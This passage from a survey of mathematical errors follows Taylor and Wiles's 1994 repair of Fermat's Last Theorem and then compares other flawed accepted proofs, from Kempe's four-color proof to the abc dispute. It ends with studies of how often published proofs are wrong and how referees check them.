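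Taylor, a former student of Wiles, joined him in January 1994. They first tried what Taylor called a "localized operation", making small corrections to the existing argument. In the spring they started a different argument that used the prime 2 in place of 3, but by the end of August that had failed too. By then Wiles had largely given up on the Euler system, where the original gap lay, but Taylor was not convinced that it was beyond repair.

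Other mathematicians became more pessimistic during the year. By autumn, Stewart reports, some experts expected a complete proof to take at least three more years, and others thought the gap might never be filled. Around Easter, many mathematicians received an e-mail claiming that Noam Elkies had found a counterexample to the theorem. The e-mail turned out to be an April Fools' hoax. The claimed exponent was above 10²⁰, far beyond the range computers had checked, so the known cases could not rule it out.

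Nothing in Wiles's manuscript ruled out such a counterexample either. If the Selmer group were larger than the bound, R could contain lifts that do not come from modular forms, and one of those could belong to a Frey curve. Most mathematicians expected the theorem to be true, as they had before 1993. The correct parts of the manuscript reduced the theorem to a statement about Selmer groups that nobody could prove.

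### How Taylor and Wiles got the bound

In September 1994 Wiles took one last look at the Euler system, mainly to understand exactly why it failed. On the morning of September 19, he realized that he could use what he was looking at to complete an approach he had abandoned in the summer of 1991, when he learned of Flach's work.

The older approach enlarges R and T by allowing lifts to behave badly at a few extra primes, called auxiliary primes. The enlarged rings are easier to compare than the original ones. Faltings describes a streamlined version. When the starting prime is 3, it begins with the minimal case, where every prime at which the curve has bad reduction (where roots of the cubic coincide) already shows up in the matrices modulo 3.

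1. Let r be the smallest number of generators for R. This means that every element of R is a power series in r chosen elements, possibly with relations between them.
2. Choose r auxiliary primes that all leave remainder 1 on division by 3ᵏ, for a large k. With a suitable choice, the enlarged version of R still needs only r generators.
3. The enlarged version of T contains r new elements, one for each auxiliary prime. Their only relations say that the 3ᵏ-th power of each one is 1. Setting all of them equal to 1 gives back the original T.
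4. Repeat this with larger and larger k. The relations in step 3 get weaker, and in the limit they disappear, leaving r completely independent elements.
5. The limit of the enlarged rings T now has r independent elements, but it needs only r generators. Any relation between the generators would leave too little room for the independent elements, so there are none. The same holds for the limit of the enlarged rings R, and the two limits are equal.
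6. Set the r new elements equal to 1 on both sides. The limits turn back into the original R and T, so R = T.

The last step also shows that T has r generators and r relations. Such a ring is called a complete intersection, and Wiles had been unable to prove in 1991 that T was one. By his numerical test, the two counts are equal when R = T and the ring is a complete intersection. The Selmer group therefore has exactly the size that Wiles had meant to establish with the Euler system.

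The general case follows from the minimal one by allowing more primes of bad reduction. Each added prime increases the count for R by at most a certain factor, and earlier work by Ribet and Yasutaka Ihara shows that it increases the count for T by at least the same factor, so the counts stay equal.

Most of the ingredients had been available for some time. The idea of using primes with remainder 1 modulo higher and higher powers came from Wiles's earlier work in Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory that studies infinite towers of number systems. In his first attempt at this problem, he had used primes with remainder −1 because his geometric methods did not work in general for remainder 1. At the 1993 conference in Cambridge, Ehud de Shalit told him about a result for primes with remainder 1. In early 1994 Henri Darmon encouraged him to explain part of the old argument, and when he did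 so in a lecture at Princeton, he switched to these primes, as he writes, "almost unconsciously". He still did not think of returning to the old approach, because he believed the Euler system was the right one.

Wiles told Taylor, and they spent the next few days checking the details. On October 25 they released two manuscripts, a long one by Wiles and a short one by both of them that proves the Hecke rings are complete intersections. Rubin (1994) announced the manuscripts to other mathematicians in *update on Fermat's Last Theorem* and called the earlier problem "a serious gap". A few people had received the manuscripts some weeks earlier, but Rubin still recommended caution for a little longer. The papers appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in May 1995, about 31 years before Anthropic's formal proof of the theorem.

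### Did they close the gap or avoid it?

Faltings writes that the paper by Taylor and Wiles "does not close this gap but circumvents it." This is right if the gap is the unfinished Euler system, since Taylor and Wiles did not construct the missing levels and the published proof does not need them. Rubin noted that the new argument was considerably shorter and simpler because it no longer used the Euler system. In December 1993 Wiles had predicted that he would finish the calculation with the ideas from his lectures, but he did not.

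But the larger argument needed only an upper bound on the Selmer group, not specifically an Euler system. The repair proves such a bound, so everything that Wiles had built on it could stay. Rubin's review, *Modular Elliptic Curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, describes the published proof as very close to the outline in the lectures. Wiles's gap resembles Euler's rather than Lamé's in that the statement in the gap was true and a different argument proved it.

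The failed method also helped Wiles find the repair. He first noticed the importance of the special auxiliary primes in 1992, while trying to extend Flach's construction. He told PBS that the obstacle to that construction was exactly what made the older approach work. If he had filled the gap in 1993 with a small correction, he might not have gone back to the auxiliary primes.

### What the repair gave number theory

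The repair proved more useful than the missing step might have been, because the comparison of R with T works for many other problems. The 1995 paper already said the method seemed well suited to all elliptic curves over the rational numbers. Six years after the Cambridge lectures, Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor announced a proof of the full Taniyama–Shimura conjecture (Darmon, 2007, *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced*).

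Taylor and Wiles got around the gap by using auxiliary primes, a technique number theorists now call the Taylor–Wiles method. In 1995 Wiles wrote that very little was known about Jean-Pierre Serre's conjecture that a large class of Galois representations modulo primes come from modular forms. Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger published a proof of the conjecture in 2009 that relies on later versions of the Taylor–Wiles method.

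## What happened to other accepted proofs that turned out to be flawed?

Wiles repaired his proof before it appeared in print. Most of the proofs below were already in journals when somebody found the flaw, and other mathematicians had been relying on the theorems, sometimes for decades. Four of the theorems have new proofs, although one of these is now in doubt. Three others were false as stated. The last case, the abc conjecture, is still in dispute.

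### Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem

According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring countries share a color. (Countries that touch only at a point do not count as neighbors.) Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof in 1879.

Kempe started from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbors. He removed such a country, X, and colored the rest of the map with four colors. When he put X back, it could take any color its neighbors did not use. The difficult case was when the neighbors used all four, because he then had to recolor part of the map.

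Kempe used what mathematicians now call Kempe chains. One such chain consists of a red country and every country that can be reached from it by passing only through red and blue ones. Swapping red and blue throughout the chain gives another valid coloring, since every other country bordering it is green or yellow.

The proof correctly handles the case where X has four neighbors, colored red, green, blue and yellow in that order around X. If the red–blue chain from the red neighbor does not reach the blue neighbor, swapping the two colors along it makes red available for X. If it does, the chain and X form a ring that separates the green neighbor from the yellow neighbor. The green–yellow chain from the green neighbor then cannot reach the yellow neighbor, so swapping the colors along that chain makes green available.

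When a country had five neighbors, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. The map below shows how these swaps can interfere with each other. Countries A to E surround X in that order, and F, G and H lie further out.

| Country | Color | Neighbors other than X |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | B, E, G |
| B | green | A, C, F, G |
| C | red | B, D, F |
| D | blue | C, E, F, H |
| E | yellow | A, D, G, H |
| F | yellow | B, C, D, G, H |
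| G | blue | A, B, E, F, H |
| H | green | D, E, F, G |

A green–blue chain, B–G–H–D, connects B to D, and a green–yellow chain, B–F–H–E, connects B to E. Swapping the colors on either chain would recolor B but turn D or E green, so green would still be unavailable. Kempe therefore tried to free red, which meant recoloring both A and C.

The green–blue chain separates C from E, so the red–yellow chain from C cannot reach E. That chain contains only C and F, and swapping its colors makes C yellow and F red. The green–yellow chain separates A from D, so the red–blue chain from A cannot reach D. That chain contains only A and G, and swapping its colors makes A blue and G red. Each swap is valid by itself, and Kempe concluded that X could be red after both. But F and G are neighbors, and both swaps together make them both red.

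Making the swaps one after the other does not help. Once F is red, the red–blue chain from A runs through G and F to D, so swapping its colors turns D red. The map can still be colored with four colors, for example with X and G red, B and D green, A, C and H blue, and E and F yellow. Kempe's method does not find such a coloring from the starting position in the table.

Percy Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's proof in 1890, 11 years after it was published, using a map of 25 countries. Peter Guthrie Tait had published a different proof in 1880, so for a decade the theorem seemed to have two proofs. Julius Petersen pointed out a gap in Tait's proof in 1891. Heawood also showed that Kempe's method proves that five colors are enough, because with five colors, a country with five neighbors never needs more than one swap.

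Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976. They kept Kempe's plan but replaced the troublesome case of five neighbors with nearly 2,000 larger arrangements of countries. Any smallest map that needed five colors would have to contain one of these arrangements, but a computer checked that none of them can occur in such a map. The theorem is now on Hales's list of results with formal proofs.

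### Dehn's lemma

Dehn's lemma is about discs that can bend and stretch like a rubber sheet, in any three-dimensional space. If such a disc passes through itself in places, but not near its edge, then some other disc with the same edge does not pass through itself at all. Max Dehn published the lemma in 1910 and used it to show that a knot's group, an algebraic object attached to the knot, determines whether the knot is really an unknotted loop.

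The sheet meets itself along curves. Dehn wanted to cut it along one of these curves, rejoin the pieces the other way so that they no longer crossed, and repeat this until no crossings remained. In 1929, Hellmuth Kneser noticed that Dehn had not shown that this works when the curves meet one another in complicated ways. The gap had gone unnoticed for 19 years, and Kneser had relied on the lemma in his own paper, which was already in press. Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma in 1957, 28 years after Kneser found the gap and five years after Dehn's death.

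Papakyriakopoulos's idea was to move the disc to a different space, where it crosses itself less. Arnold Shapiro and J. H. C. Whitehead simplified the argument in 1958, and their version goes roughly as follows.

1. Take a thin neighborhood of the disc and build a second space that covers it twice, so that two points lie above each point of the original. Lift the disc into the new space. Parts of the disc that crossed may now lie on different levels, as the ramps of a parking garage cross on the floor plan but not in the building.
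2. Repeat this with a neighborhood of the lifted disc until no further double covering exists. At that stage, a disc without crossings is easy to find.
3. Come back down one level at a time. Because each covering is only double, at most two parts of the disc land on the same place. The crossing curves are therefore separate from one another, and Dehn's cutting and rejoining removes them.

Dehn's operation was sound in this simple situation, and the new proof arranges for him to need it only there.

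### The quasithin groups

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem whose proof is spread over hundreds of papers by about a hundred mathematicians. The theorem lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete.

One of its cases concerned the quasithin groups, which roughly resemble groups of small matrices over number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on them, but never finished or published the manuscript. The specialists knew it was unpublished, so no one had to find the gap by reading a proof closely, but they disagreed about whether to call it a gap. Jean-Pierre Serre recalled in a 2003 interview that when he asked about it, they would tell him that it was not a gap, only something that nobody had written up, and that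 he could not see the difference.

The work that remained supports Serre's view. Aschbacher and Smith wrote a new proof rather than polishing Mason's manuscript, and published it in 2004 in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages. No group turned out to be missing from the list. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with another, much smaller case that was missing from the original proof.

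Until these proofs appeared, any result that relied on the full classification also lacked a complete proof, even if its own argument contained no mistake.

### Dulac's theorem and the doubts about its repair

Dulac's theorem, which Henri Dulac claimed in 1923, is that every system of equations dx/dt = P(x, y) and dy/dt = Q(x, y), where P and Q are polynomials, has only finitely many limit cycles. The equations give every point of the plane a direction and a speed, and a point that follows them traces out an orbit. A limit cycle is a closed orbit with no other closed orbits right next to it. The second part of Hilbert's sixteenth problem is the broader problem of finding the largest number of limit cycles possible for polynomials of a given degree.

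*On the monograph "Finiteness Theorems for limit cycles"* (Yeung, 2024) describes Dulac's strategy. If a system had infinitely many limit cycles, they would have to accumulate somewhere. The hard case is when they accumulate at a polycycle, a loop made of points where the motion stops and the orbits that connect them.

Dulac's argument uses a short line drawn across the loop. If an orbit starts on the line at a small distance x from the loop, f(x) is its distance from the loop when it next crosses the line. The orbit is closed exactly when f(x) = x. Dulac expanded f in terms of x and log x, and considered two possibilities.

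- If the expansion is anything other than x, the largest term in the difference makes f(x) either greater than x or less than x whenever x is small enough. There are then no closed orbits close to the loop.
- If the expansion is exactly x, Dulac concluded that f(x) = x for all small x. Every nearby orbit is then closed, so none of them is a limit cycle.

The conclusion in the second case does not follow. The function e^(−1/x) shrinks so quickly as x approaches 0 that every term of its expansion is zero. So the function

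x + e^(−1/x) sin(1/x)

has the same expansion as x, but it equals x only at 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on. These points pile up at 0, exactly as infinitely many limit cycles would pile up at the loop. Terms like e^(−1/x) really do occur in the problem. Yeung gets this one from the simple system dx/dt = x², dy/dt = −y.

According to *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* (2018), Yulij Ilyashenko found the gap in Dulac's proof in 1981, 58 years after it was published, and he and Jean Écalle independently published repairs in 1991–92. Both repairs are much longer than the original proof, and *Around Hilbert-Arnold Problem* calls them "incredibly complicated". The 2018 account treats the gap as filled and Dulac's argument as right in principle.

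Ilyashenko's repair has turned out to have gaps too. He extended f to complex numbers, where a function with a zero expansion on a large enough region must be zero. This justifies the second case. But at some of the stopping points, the change of coordinates he used does not usually keep real numbers real. The terms of the expansion are then complex numbers, which may be neither positive nor negative, and this creates a problem for the first case. Ilyashenko took real parts to avoid it, but in 2021 he told a conference at the Fields Institute in Toronto that doing so loses the property he needed for the second case.

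Yeung had begun work in 2020 on a more accessible version of the proof, and tried to save the proof by restricting it to systems where the coordinates stay real. He then found another mistake that occurs even in those systems. Ilyashenko had claimed that a certain combination of functions always stays within a particular class, which he needed to show that the expansion has a largest term. Yeung gives a counterexample. He also confirms that Ilyashenko's treatment of the second case is correct for all polycycles. Ilyashenko's earlier proof for polycycles with only the simplest kind of stopping point has never been in question.

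Nobody has found an error in Écalle's proof, but Yeung says the mathematical community has not digested it, and he conjectures that someone can work it out in full detail without new difficulties. He also thinks that having two independent proofs held the subject back, because partial results no longer seemed worth much attention. Some researchers have become careful about what they rely on. *A note on Hilbert 16th Problem* (2024) mentions a possible gap in Ilyashenko's proof and points out that its own results do not need the finiteness theorem.

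In 2026 OpenAI released a preprint on the stronger question that gives a proof that the number of limit cycles has a bound depending only on the degree. If the proof is correct, it implies Dulac's theorem. Chen, Xiao and Zhang (2026) write in *Some new criteria for the uniqueness of limit cycles in Rayleigh-Liénard systems* that the preprint's arguments call for "careful independent verification". No one has found a system with infinitely many limit cycles, but more than a century after Dulac's paper it is still hard to say who has proved that no such system exists.

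### Three theorems that were false as stated

Hilbert's twenty-first problem asks for a system of linear differential equations whose solutions behave in a prescribed way around certain singular points. With one unknown function, the equation is

dy/dx = (a₁/(x − p₁) + ··· + aₙ/(x − pₙ)) y,

and its solution is the product of the powers (x − pⱼ) to the aⱼ. Going once around pⱼ in the complex plane multiplies the solution by e^(2πi aⱼ). The problem gives the multipliers and asks for the numbers aⱼ, which must add up to zero to avoid another singular point at infinity. Each multiplier determines its aⱼ only up to a whole number. Since the multipliers have product 1, the aⱼ add up to a whole number, and changing the last one by a whole number makes the sum zero.

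With several unknown functions, the multipliers are matrices. Josip Plemelj published a solution in 1908. He correctly found a system with the required simple form at every singular point but one, then claimed that he could adjust the last point as well. That step works if at least one of the matrices is diagonalizable, meaning that it only stretches space along independent directions. Ilyashenko, who found Dulac's gap, was among those who questioned the step, and in 1989, after the theorem had stood for 81 years, Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample with four singular points and 3×3 matrices. Bolibrukh and Vladimir Kostov later proved that a solution always exists if the matrices are irreducible, meaning that no smaller nonzero space is preserved by all of them.

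Jan-Erik Roos's theorem of 1961 also failed because an argument did not carry over to a more general setting. Take an endless sequence of abelian groups, each mapped onto the one before it:

··· → A₃ → A₂ → A₁.

Given an element of A₁, one can choose an element of A₂ that maps to it, then an element of A₃ that maps to that one, and so on. Because there is always a next element to choose, an error term called the first derived limit, or lim¹, is zero for such a sequence. Roos claimed the same for abelian categories in which products behave well. The objects of an abelian category resemble abelian groups, but they need not have elements to choose.

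Many mathematicians used the theorem in the 41 years before Amnon Neeman published a counterexample in 2002. Roos published a corrected version in 2006, which adds the condition that the category has a set of generators, objects that can replace elements for many purposes. Most of the categories people had in mind satisfy this condition, and Neeman had to build unusual ones for his counterexample.

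Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published the third theorem in 1991. They claimed that strict ∞-groupoids can describe every space up to continuous deformation. An ∞-groupoid records the points of a space, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on. In a strict ∞-groupoid, the rules for combining these hold as exact equations.

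In 1998 Carlos Simpson showed that strict ∞-groupoids cannot describe an ordinary sphere. On a sphere, one can slide two deformations past each other, and carrying one all the way around the other gives a motion that cannot be deformed away. In a strict ∞-groupoid, the equations make the order of the two deformations irrelevant, so nothing in it can represent this motion.

Simpson did not identify the false step in the 1991 proof. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky recalled in a 2014 essay that he kept believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013. For 15 years there was both a proof and a counterexample, and he could not tell from the conflict alone which was wrong.

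By 2013 Voevodsky was already using a proof assistant, partly because of another mistake. In 1999–2000 he lectured on a paper important to his work on algebraic geometry, for which he won a Fields Medal in 2002. Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. While preparing the lectures, Voevodsky found that a key lemma he had written roughly seven years earlier was false. He proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for his applications. He wrote that the experience scared him because other mathematicians had studied the paper without noticing the mistake. He began looking for a way to check his proofs by computer, and later developed new foundations for mathematics that suit proof assistants and wrote a library for Rocq.

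### The abc conjecture

The sum of two whole numbers with no common factor is rarely larger than the product of the different primes that divide either number or their sum. One exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is 30. The abc conjecture, as O'Neil (2012) states it in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, is that for any exponent greater than 1, the sum exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases. It would have large consequences, including for Fermat's Last Theorem. In a counterexample to the theorem, xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, the product of the primes is at most xyz, which is less than z³, so the conjecture allows only finitely many counterexamples with exponents of 4 or more.

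In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released a proof in four papers totaling about 500 pages. The papers develop inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), a subject he created. By November, O'Neil had objected that an argument becomes a proof only when its author convinces other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's responsibility rather than theirs.

The dispute has centered on Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, the inequality that leads to the abc conjecture. Mochizuki derives it from Theorem 3.11, which describes a procedure with many possible outputs. The general form of the argument is that if a number is one of the possible outputs, and no output is larger than 10, then the number is at most 10. This requires knowing that the number is among the outputs and is measured on the same scale.

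Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. In a report they released later that year, they said they could find no proof of Corollary 3.12. The argument uses several copies of the real numbers as scales. When Scholze and Stix matched up the copies consistently, factors of j² appeared, for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The inequality can hold only if it leaves enough slack to absorb these factors, which makes it too weak to be useful. They did not think a small change could repair the proof.

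Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had simplified the theory wrongly, by treating objects as identical when the theory has to keep them separate, and he has repeated and extended this reply several times. The blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, which sides with Scholze and Stix, reports a 65-page manuscript in which Mochizuki describes the dispute in terms of the difference between logical "and" and logical "or". Mochizuki's (2025) *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* returns to when copies may be treated as identical, under the heading of mathematical misunderstandings. In 2021 a journal of his own institute published the four papers. Mochizuki is its chief editor, though he did not handle the submission. Publication changed few minds, and most number theorists outside his circle regard the conjecture as open.

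Two groups are now trying to formalize the theory in Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) is a preliminary report on Mochizuki's joint work with Yuichiro Hoshi, Go Yamashita and others. It presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification, and includes "skeletal" code for the last step to Corollary 3.12. Such code can make the intended logic clearer, but it does not settle the dispute unless it also proves the disputed identification. Lean would accept a proof that the corollary's inequality follows from the identification, whether or not the identification is correct.

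The other group, Project LANA, belongs to a mathematics center at ZEN University in Japan, which describes IUT as a theory without consensus among mathematicians. Fumiharu Kato leads the project, which has been running in full since September 2024 and also aims to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry, the field that IUT grew out of. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarizes the interim report that the project published in July 2026. Many of the project's members still do not understand how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. They cannot see why two calculations of the same volume are "tautologically equivalent", as the proof requires, or how to match one of the several possible outputs with the input data.

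The members of Project LANA are suspending judgment, saying that there may be a mathematical gap or that they may not understand the theory deeply enough. Katz was in much the same position with Wiles's manuscript in August 1993, but Wiles soon agreed that there was a gap. Mochizuki maintains that his proof is complete, so the project's members have to state the disputed step precisely enough for Lean before they can find out whether there is a gap.

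### The cases side by side

| Theorem | Proof | Flaw found | False or missing step | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-color theorem | Kempe, 1879 | Heawood, 1890 | Two color swaps can interfere | True; Appel and Haken, 1976 |
| Dehn's lemma | Dehn, 1910 | Kneser, 1929 | Removing crossings when their curves meet | True; Papakyriakopoulos, 1957 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Announced in the early 1980s | Specialists knew of the unfinished manuscript | The quasithin case | True; Aschbacher and Smith, 2004 |
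| Dulac's theorem | Dulac, 1923 | Ilyashenko, 1981 | The expansion does not determine the function | Ilyashenko's repair has gaps; few have digested Écalle's |
| Hilbert's 21st problem | Plemelj, 1908 | Bolibrukh's counterexample, 1989 | Adjusting the last singular point | False in general; true for irreducible matrices |
| Vanishing of lim¹ | Roos, 1961 | Neeman, 2002 | Choosing elements where there may be none | False in general; true with a set of generators (Roos, 2006) |
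| Strict ∞-groupoids describe all spaces | Kapranov and Voevodsky, 1991 | Simpson, 1998 | Simpson gave a counterexample without locating the error | False |
| The abc conjecture | Mochizuki, 2012 | Scholze and Stix, 2018 (disputed) | From Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 | No consensus that there is a proof |

This table is a poor guide to how often a theorem survives when its proof fails, because its cases are famous, and famous theorems attract people who are willing to repair them. Papakyriakopoulos spent years on Dehn's lemma, and Aschbacher and Smith wrote more than 1,200 pages because so much other mathematics depended on the classification. Hardly anyone would do this for a minor lemma that two later papers cite. If its proof is wrong, most likely a few specialists stop using it or nobody notices. Historians have nothing to write about in such cases, so collections of well-known cases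 contain too many successful repairs.

The table is also biased in the other direction, because it omits small gaps that were easily repaired. Neeman's counterexample was published in a leading journal because so many people had believed the theorem, whereas a one-page correction of a small gap attracts no attention. We cannot tell from these cases alone which omission matters more.

The dates have a similar problem, because the table can include only flaws that somebody has found and so leaves out those that have lasted longest. The last column may also change. A table made in 2018 would probably have listed Dulac's theorem as repaired.

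## How often are published proofs wrong, and how well do readers notice?

Measuring how often published proofs are wrong would require experts to check every line of a random sample of papers. Nobody seems to have done this for mathematics as a whole, which is understandable, since Katz spent two months checking just one part of Wiles's manuscript. Researchers have instead counted the corrections that journals print, gone through one careful reviewer's reports, watched mathematicians judge short proofs and, recently, run AI systems over thousands of papers. Their figures range from a few papers in 10,000 to one in three, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

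### Printed corrections

A journal that learns of a mistake in a paper may print a notice called an erratum or corrigendum. In *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature*, Grcar (2013) compared the number of these notices with the number of papers published. This ratio measures how often journals print corrections, but it is a poor estimate of how many papers are wrong. According to Leslie Lamport's *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), Grcar acknowledges that few errors lead to a notice.

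An error is counted only if someone reads the proof closely enough to notice it, that person reports it, the author agrees, and the journal prints a correction. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of all papers contain an error and that each of these four steps happens half the time. Journals would then print corrections to only about 2% of papers.

Mathematicians have described failures both to notice errors and to correct them. *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012) describes an error in a monograph that went unnoticed for about 15 years, although other published work depended on the result. It also criticizes some authors and editors for showing little interest in dealing with flaws. In *Reliable Research Literature*, a 2007 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Cain accuses some well-regarded journals of ignoring reports of serious errors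 or obstructing corrections. Neither source gives figures, so we can't tell how common these failures are.

Other authors correct their errors outside the journal. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls an earlier blog post in which he admitted four substantive errors in his published papers, none of which affected a paper's main message. He found one "post of shame" easier to write than separate errata, and thought it would reach more readers. A count of journal notices would miss corrections like these, as well as those that circulate only by word of mouth. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that experts know of many mistakes that nobody has written down.

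Word of mouth about errors does not protect people outside the group that shares it. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, discusses a false result in a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further errors. Corrections can also take decades, as they did for Dehn's lemma and Plemelj's theorem, so a low correction rate for recent papers may only mean that there has been little time to correct them.

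Hauptman, Armbrecht and colleagues (2014), in *Errata in medical publications*, found 4.2 errata for every 100 articles, with a higher rate in journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. These journals probably have more readers looking for mistakes and are more willing to print corrections, rather than publishing less reliable papers. A mathematics journal with many errata may likewise be a careful one.

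Retractions, in which a publisher withdraws a paper, are an even worse guide to how often proofs are wrong. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) analyzes 46,087 retractions from all fields. Elsevier retracted about 4 papers in every 10,000 and Hindawi about 320. Both rates depend heavily on misconduct and on each publisher's policy. A single incident accounts for 98.3% of the 354 retractions at ACM, a large computer science publisher. An honest mistake, such as a false lemma, will seldom show up in such data.

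### One careful reviewer

The best-known figure for mathematics is that about a third of published papers contain an error. It comes from the reviews of one person, the Berkeley algebraist George Bergman, in *Mathematical Reviews*, an American Mathematical Society publication that prints short reviews of papers already published in journals. Most of its reviewers do not check the proofs, but Bergman read the papers carefully. Lamport counted how many of Bergman's reviews reported a serious error.

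| | First 51 reviews | All 84 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an error in a proof or a result | 17 | 28 |
| Reported an incorrect result | 8 | 11 |

Bergman found an error in one paper in three and a false result in about one in eight. People often confuse the two figures. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport apologized for having told audiences over the previous ten years that a third of refereed papers contain incorrect theorems, when he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

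These numbers have an advantage over any count of corrections because they start with papers that someone has read. But with only 84 papers, the one-third figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the sample had been random. It was not random, since all the papers were in Bergman's specialty, ring theory. Lamport knows of no reason to expect other fields to be very different, but he has no data on them. The errors were not all independent, since two of the eight false results in the first column came from relying on other papers in the sample that Bergman had found to be incorrect. Lamport also points out that two of the papers without errors only corrected errors Bergman had reported earlier, and so should not have been counted.

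Lamport counted an incorrect statement as an error only if the author had believed it. This separates real mistakes from misprints, but it requires judging what the author was thinking. He takes some comfort from having classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and reached the same total. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the second time he could not decide about one review and classified it so that the total would match. He has invited others to classify the reviews independently.

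The measured error rate depends as much on the definition of an error as on the sample of papers. Under Lamport's definition, an unproved step is not an error if the statement is true, so Euler's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 3 might not count as wrong. Brent's definition is broader and includes unjustified assumptions and gaps that need filling. The same 84 papers could give a higher rate under Brent's definition, and a much lower one if only false main theorems counted.

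An unnamed former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* reportedly put the share of published proofs that are flawed even higher, at about half. The estimate comes from a 1990 article by Michael de Villiers, quoted in a reader's comment on Shape of Code's *what is the error rate for published mathematical proofs* (2013). An editor there would have seen many reviews, but the estimate is little more than an anecdote without a count or a definition of "flawed".

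### Mathematicians judging short proofs

The referees had not found the errors that Bergman reported. They may never have checked the steps in question, or they may have checked them and either missed the problem or not regarded it as one. Researchers in mathematics education have studied the second possibility by giving mathematicians short arguments and asking whether each was a valid proof.

For *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Keith Weber (2008) observed eight mathematicians checking arguments and then interviewed them. When they doubted a step, they sometimes wrote out a rigorous proof of it, but they also reasoned informally and tried examples. How they checked an argument depended partly on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written it.

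Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas, while the mathematicians moved back and forth more between consecutive lines, as one would expect of people looking for reasons the author had left out. Even so, the mathematicians did not always agree on whether a short argument was valid.

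The largest of these experiments used a single argument from undergraduate calculus. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a proof that the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm. In substance, it goes like this:

1. For any k other than −1, the area under the curve tᵏ between t = 1 and t = x is (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1).
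2. As k approaches −1, this expression approaches ln x.
3. As k approaches −1, the curve tᵏ approaches the curve 1/t.
4. So the area under 1/t between 1 and x is ln x.

The conclusion is true, but step 4 assumes that if the curves approach a limit, the areas under them approach the area under the limiting curve. This isn't always true. For example, a rectangle of height n standing on the interval from 0 to 1/n always has area 1, but as n grows, the height above any fixed point eventually drops to 0 and stays there, so the limiting curve has area 0. The assumption is correct in the calculus proof, and one line can justify it. The ratio of tᵏ to 1/t is tᵏ⁺¹, which lies between 1 and xᵏ⁺¹ for every t between 1 and x, and xᵏ⁺¹ approaches 1.

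Roughly a quarter of the mathematicians judged the proof valid and the rest judged it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When the researchers showed those who had accepted the proof an objection raised by other mathematicians, most did not change their minds.

That last result suggests that the two groups differed in what they expected the proof to include, not in whether they had spotted the problem. Some mathematicians think an author may leave the missing line to the reader, and others think a proof at this level has to include it. Two competent referees could therefore disagree about whether a paper has a gap even if both understood every step. The researchers conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

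These experiments are weaker evidence of how often specialists miss real errors. The arguments were short and elementary, the participants had no stake in the result, and they could not ask the author questions, as Katz did almost daily. A direct test would insert known errors into research papers and send the papers to referees who were unaware of the errors. Sara Schroter and colleagues did this in 2008 with reviewers for a medical journal, the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine major errors in the first paper they received. A similar experiment in mathematics would be hard to run because each trial could take weeks of a specialist's time.

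### What referees check

The other possibility is that referees do not check every step, and there is good evidence for it. Christian Geist, Benedikt Löwe and Bart Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer Review and Knowledge by Testimony in Mathematics*, surveyed editors of mathematics journals about what they expect of referees. Some wanted a referee to check all the proofs in detail, while others were satisfied if the referee checked some of them. Publication in a refereed journal therefore does not guarantee that anyone besides the author has worked through the whole argument, and the reader usually cannot find out which standard applied.

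Line Edslev Andersen, a philosopher of science, interviewed a small group of research mathematicians about how they referee. They said they checked selectively, concentrating on the parts that seemed new, surprising or likely to contain a mistake. They paid less attention to familiar types of argument that led to conclusions they expected. In *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs*, Andersen uses the interviews to examine which gaps authors can deliberately leave in a published proof.

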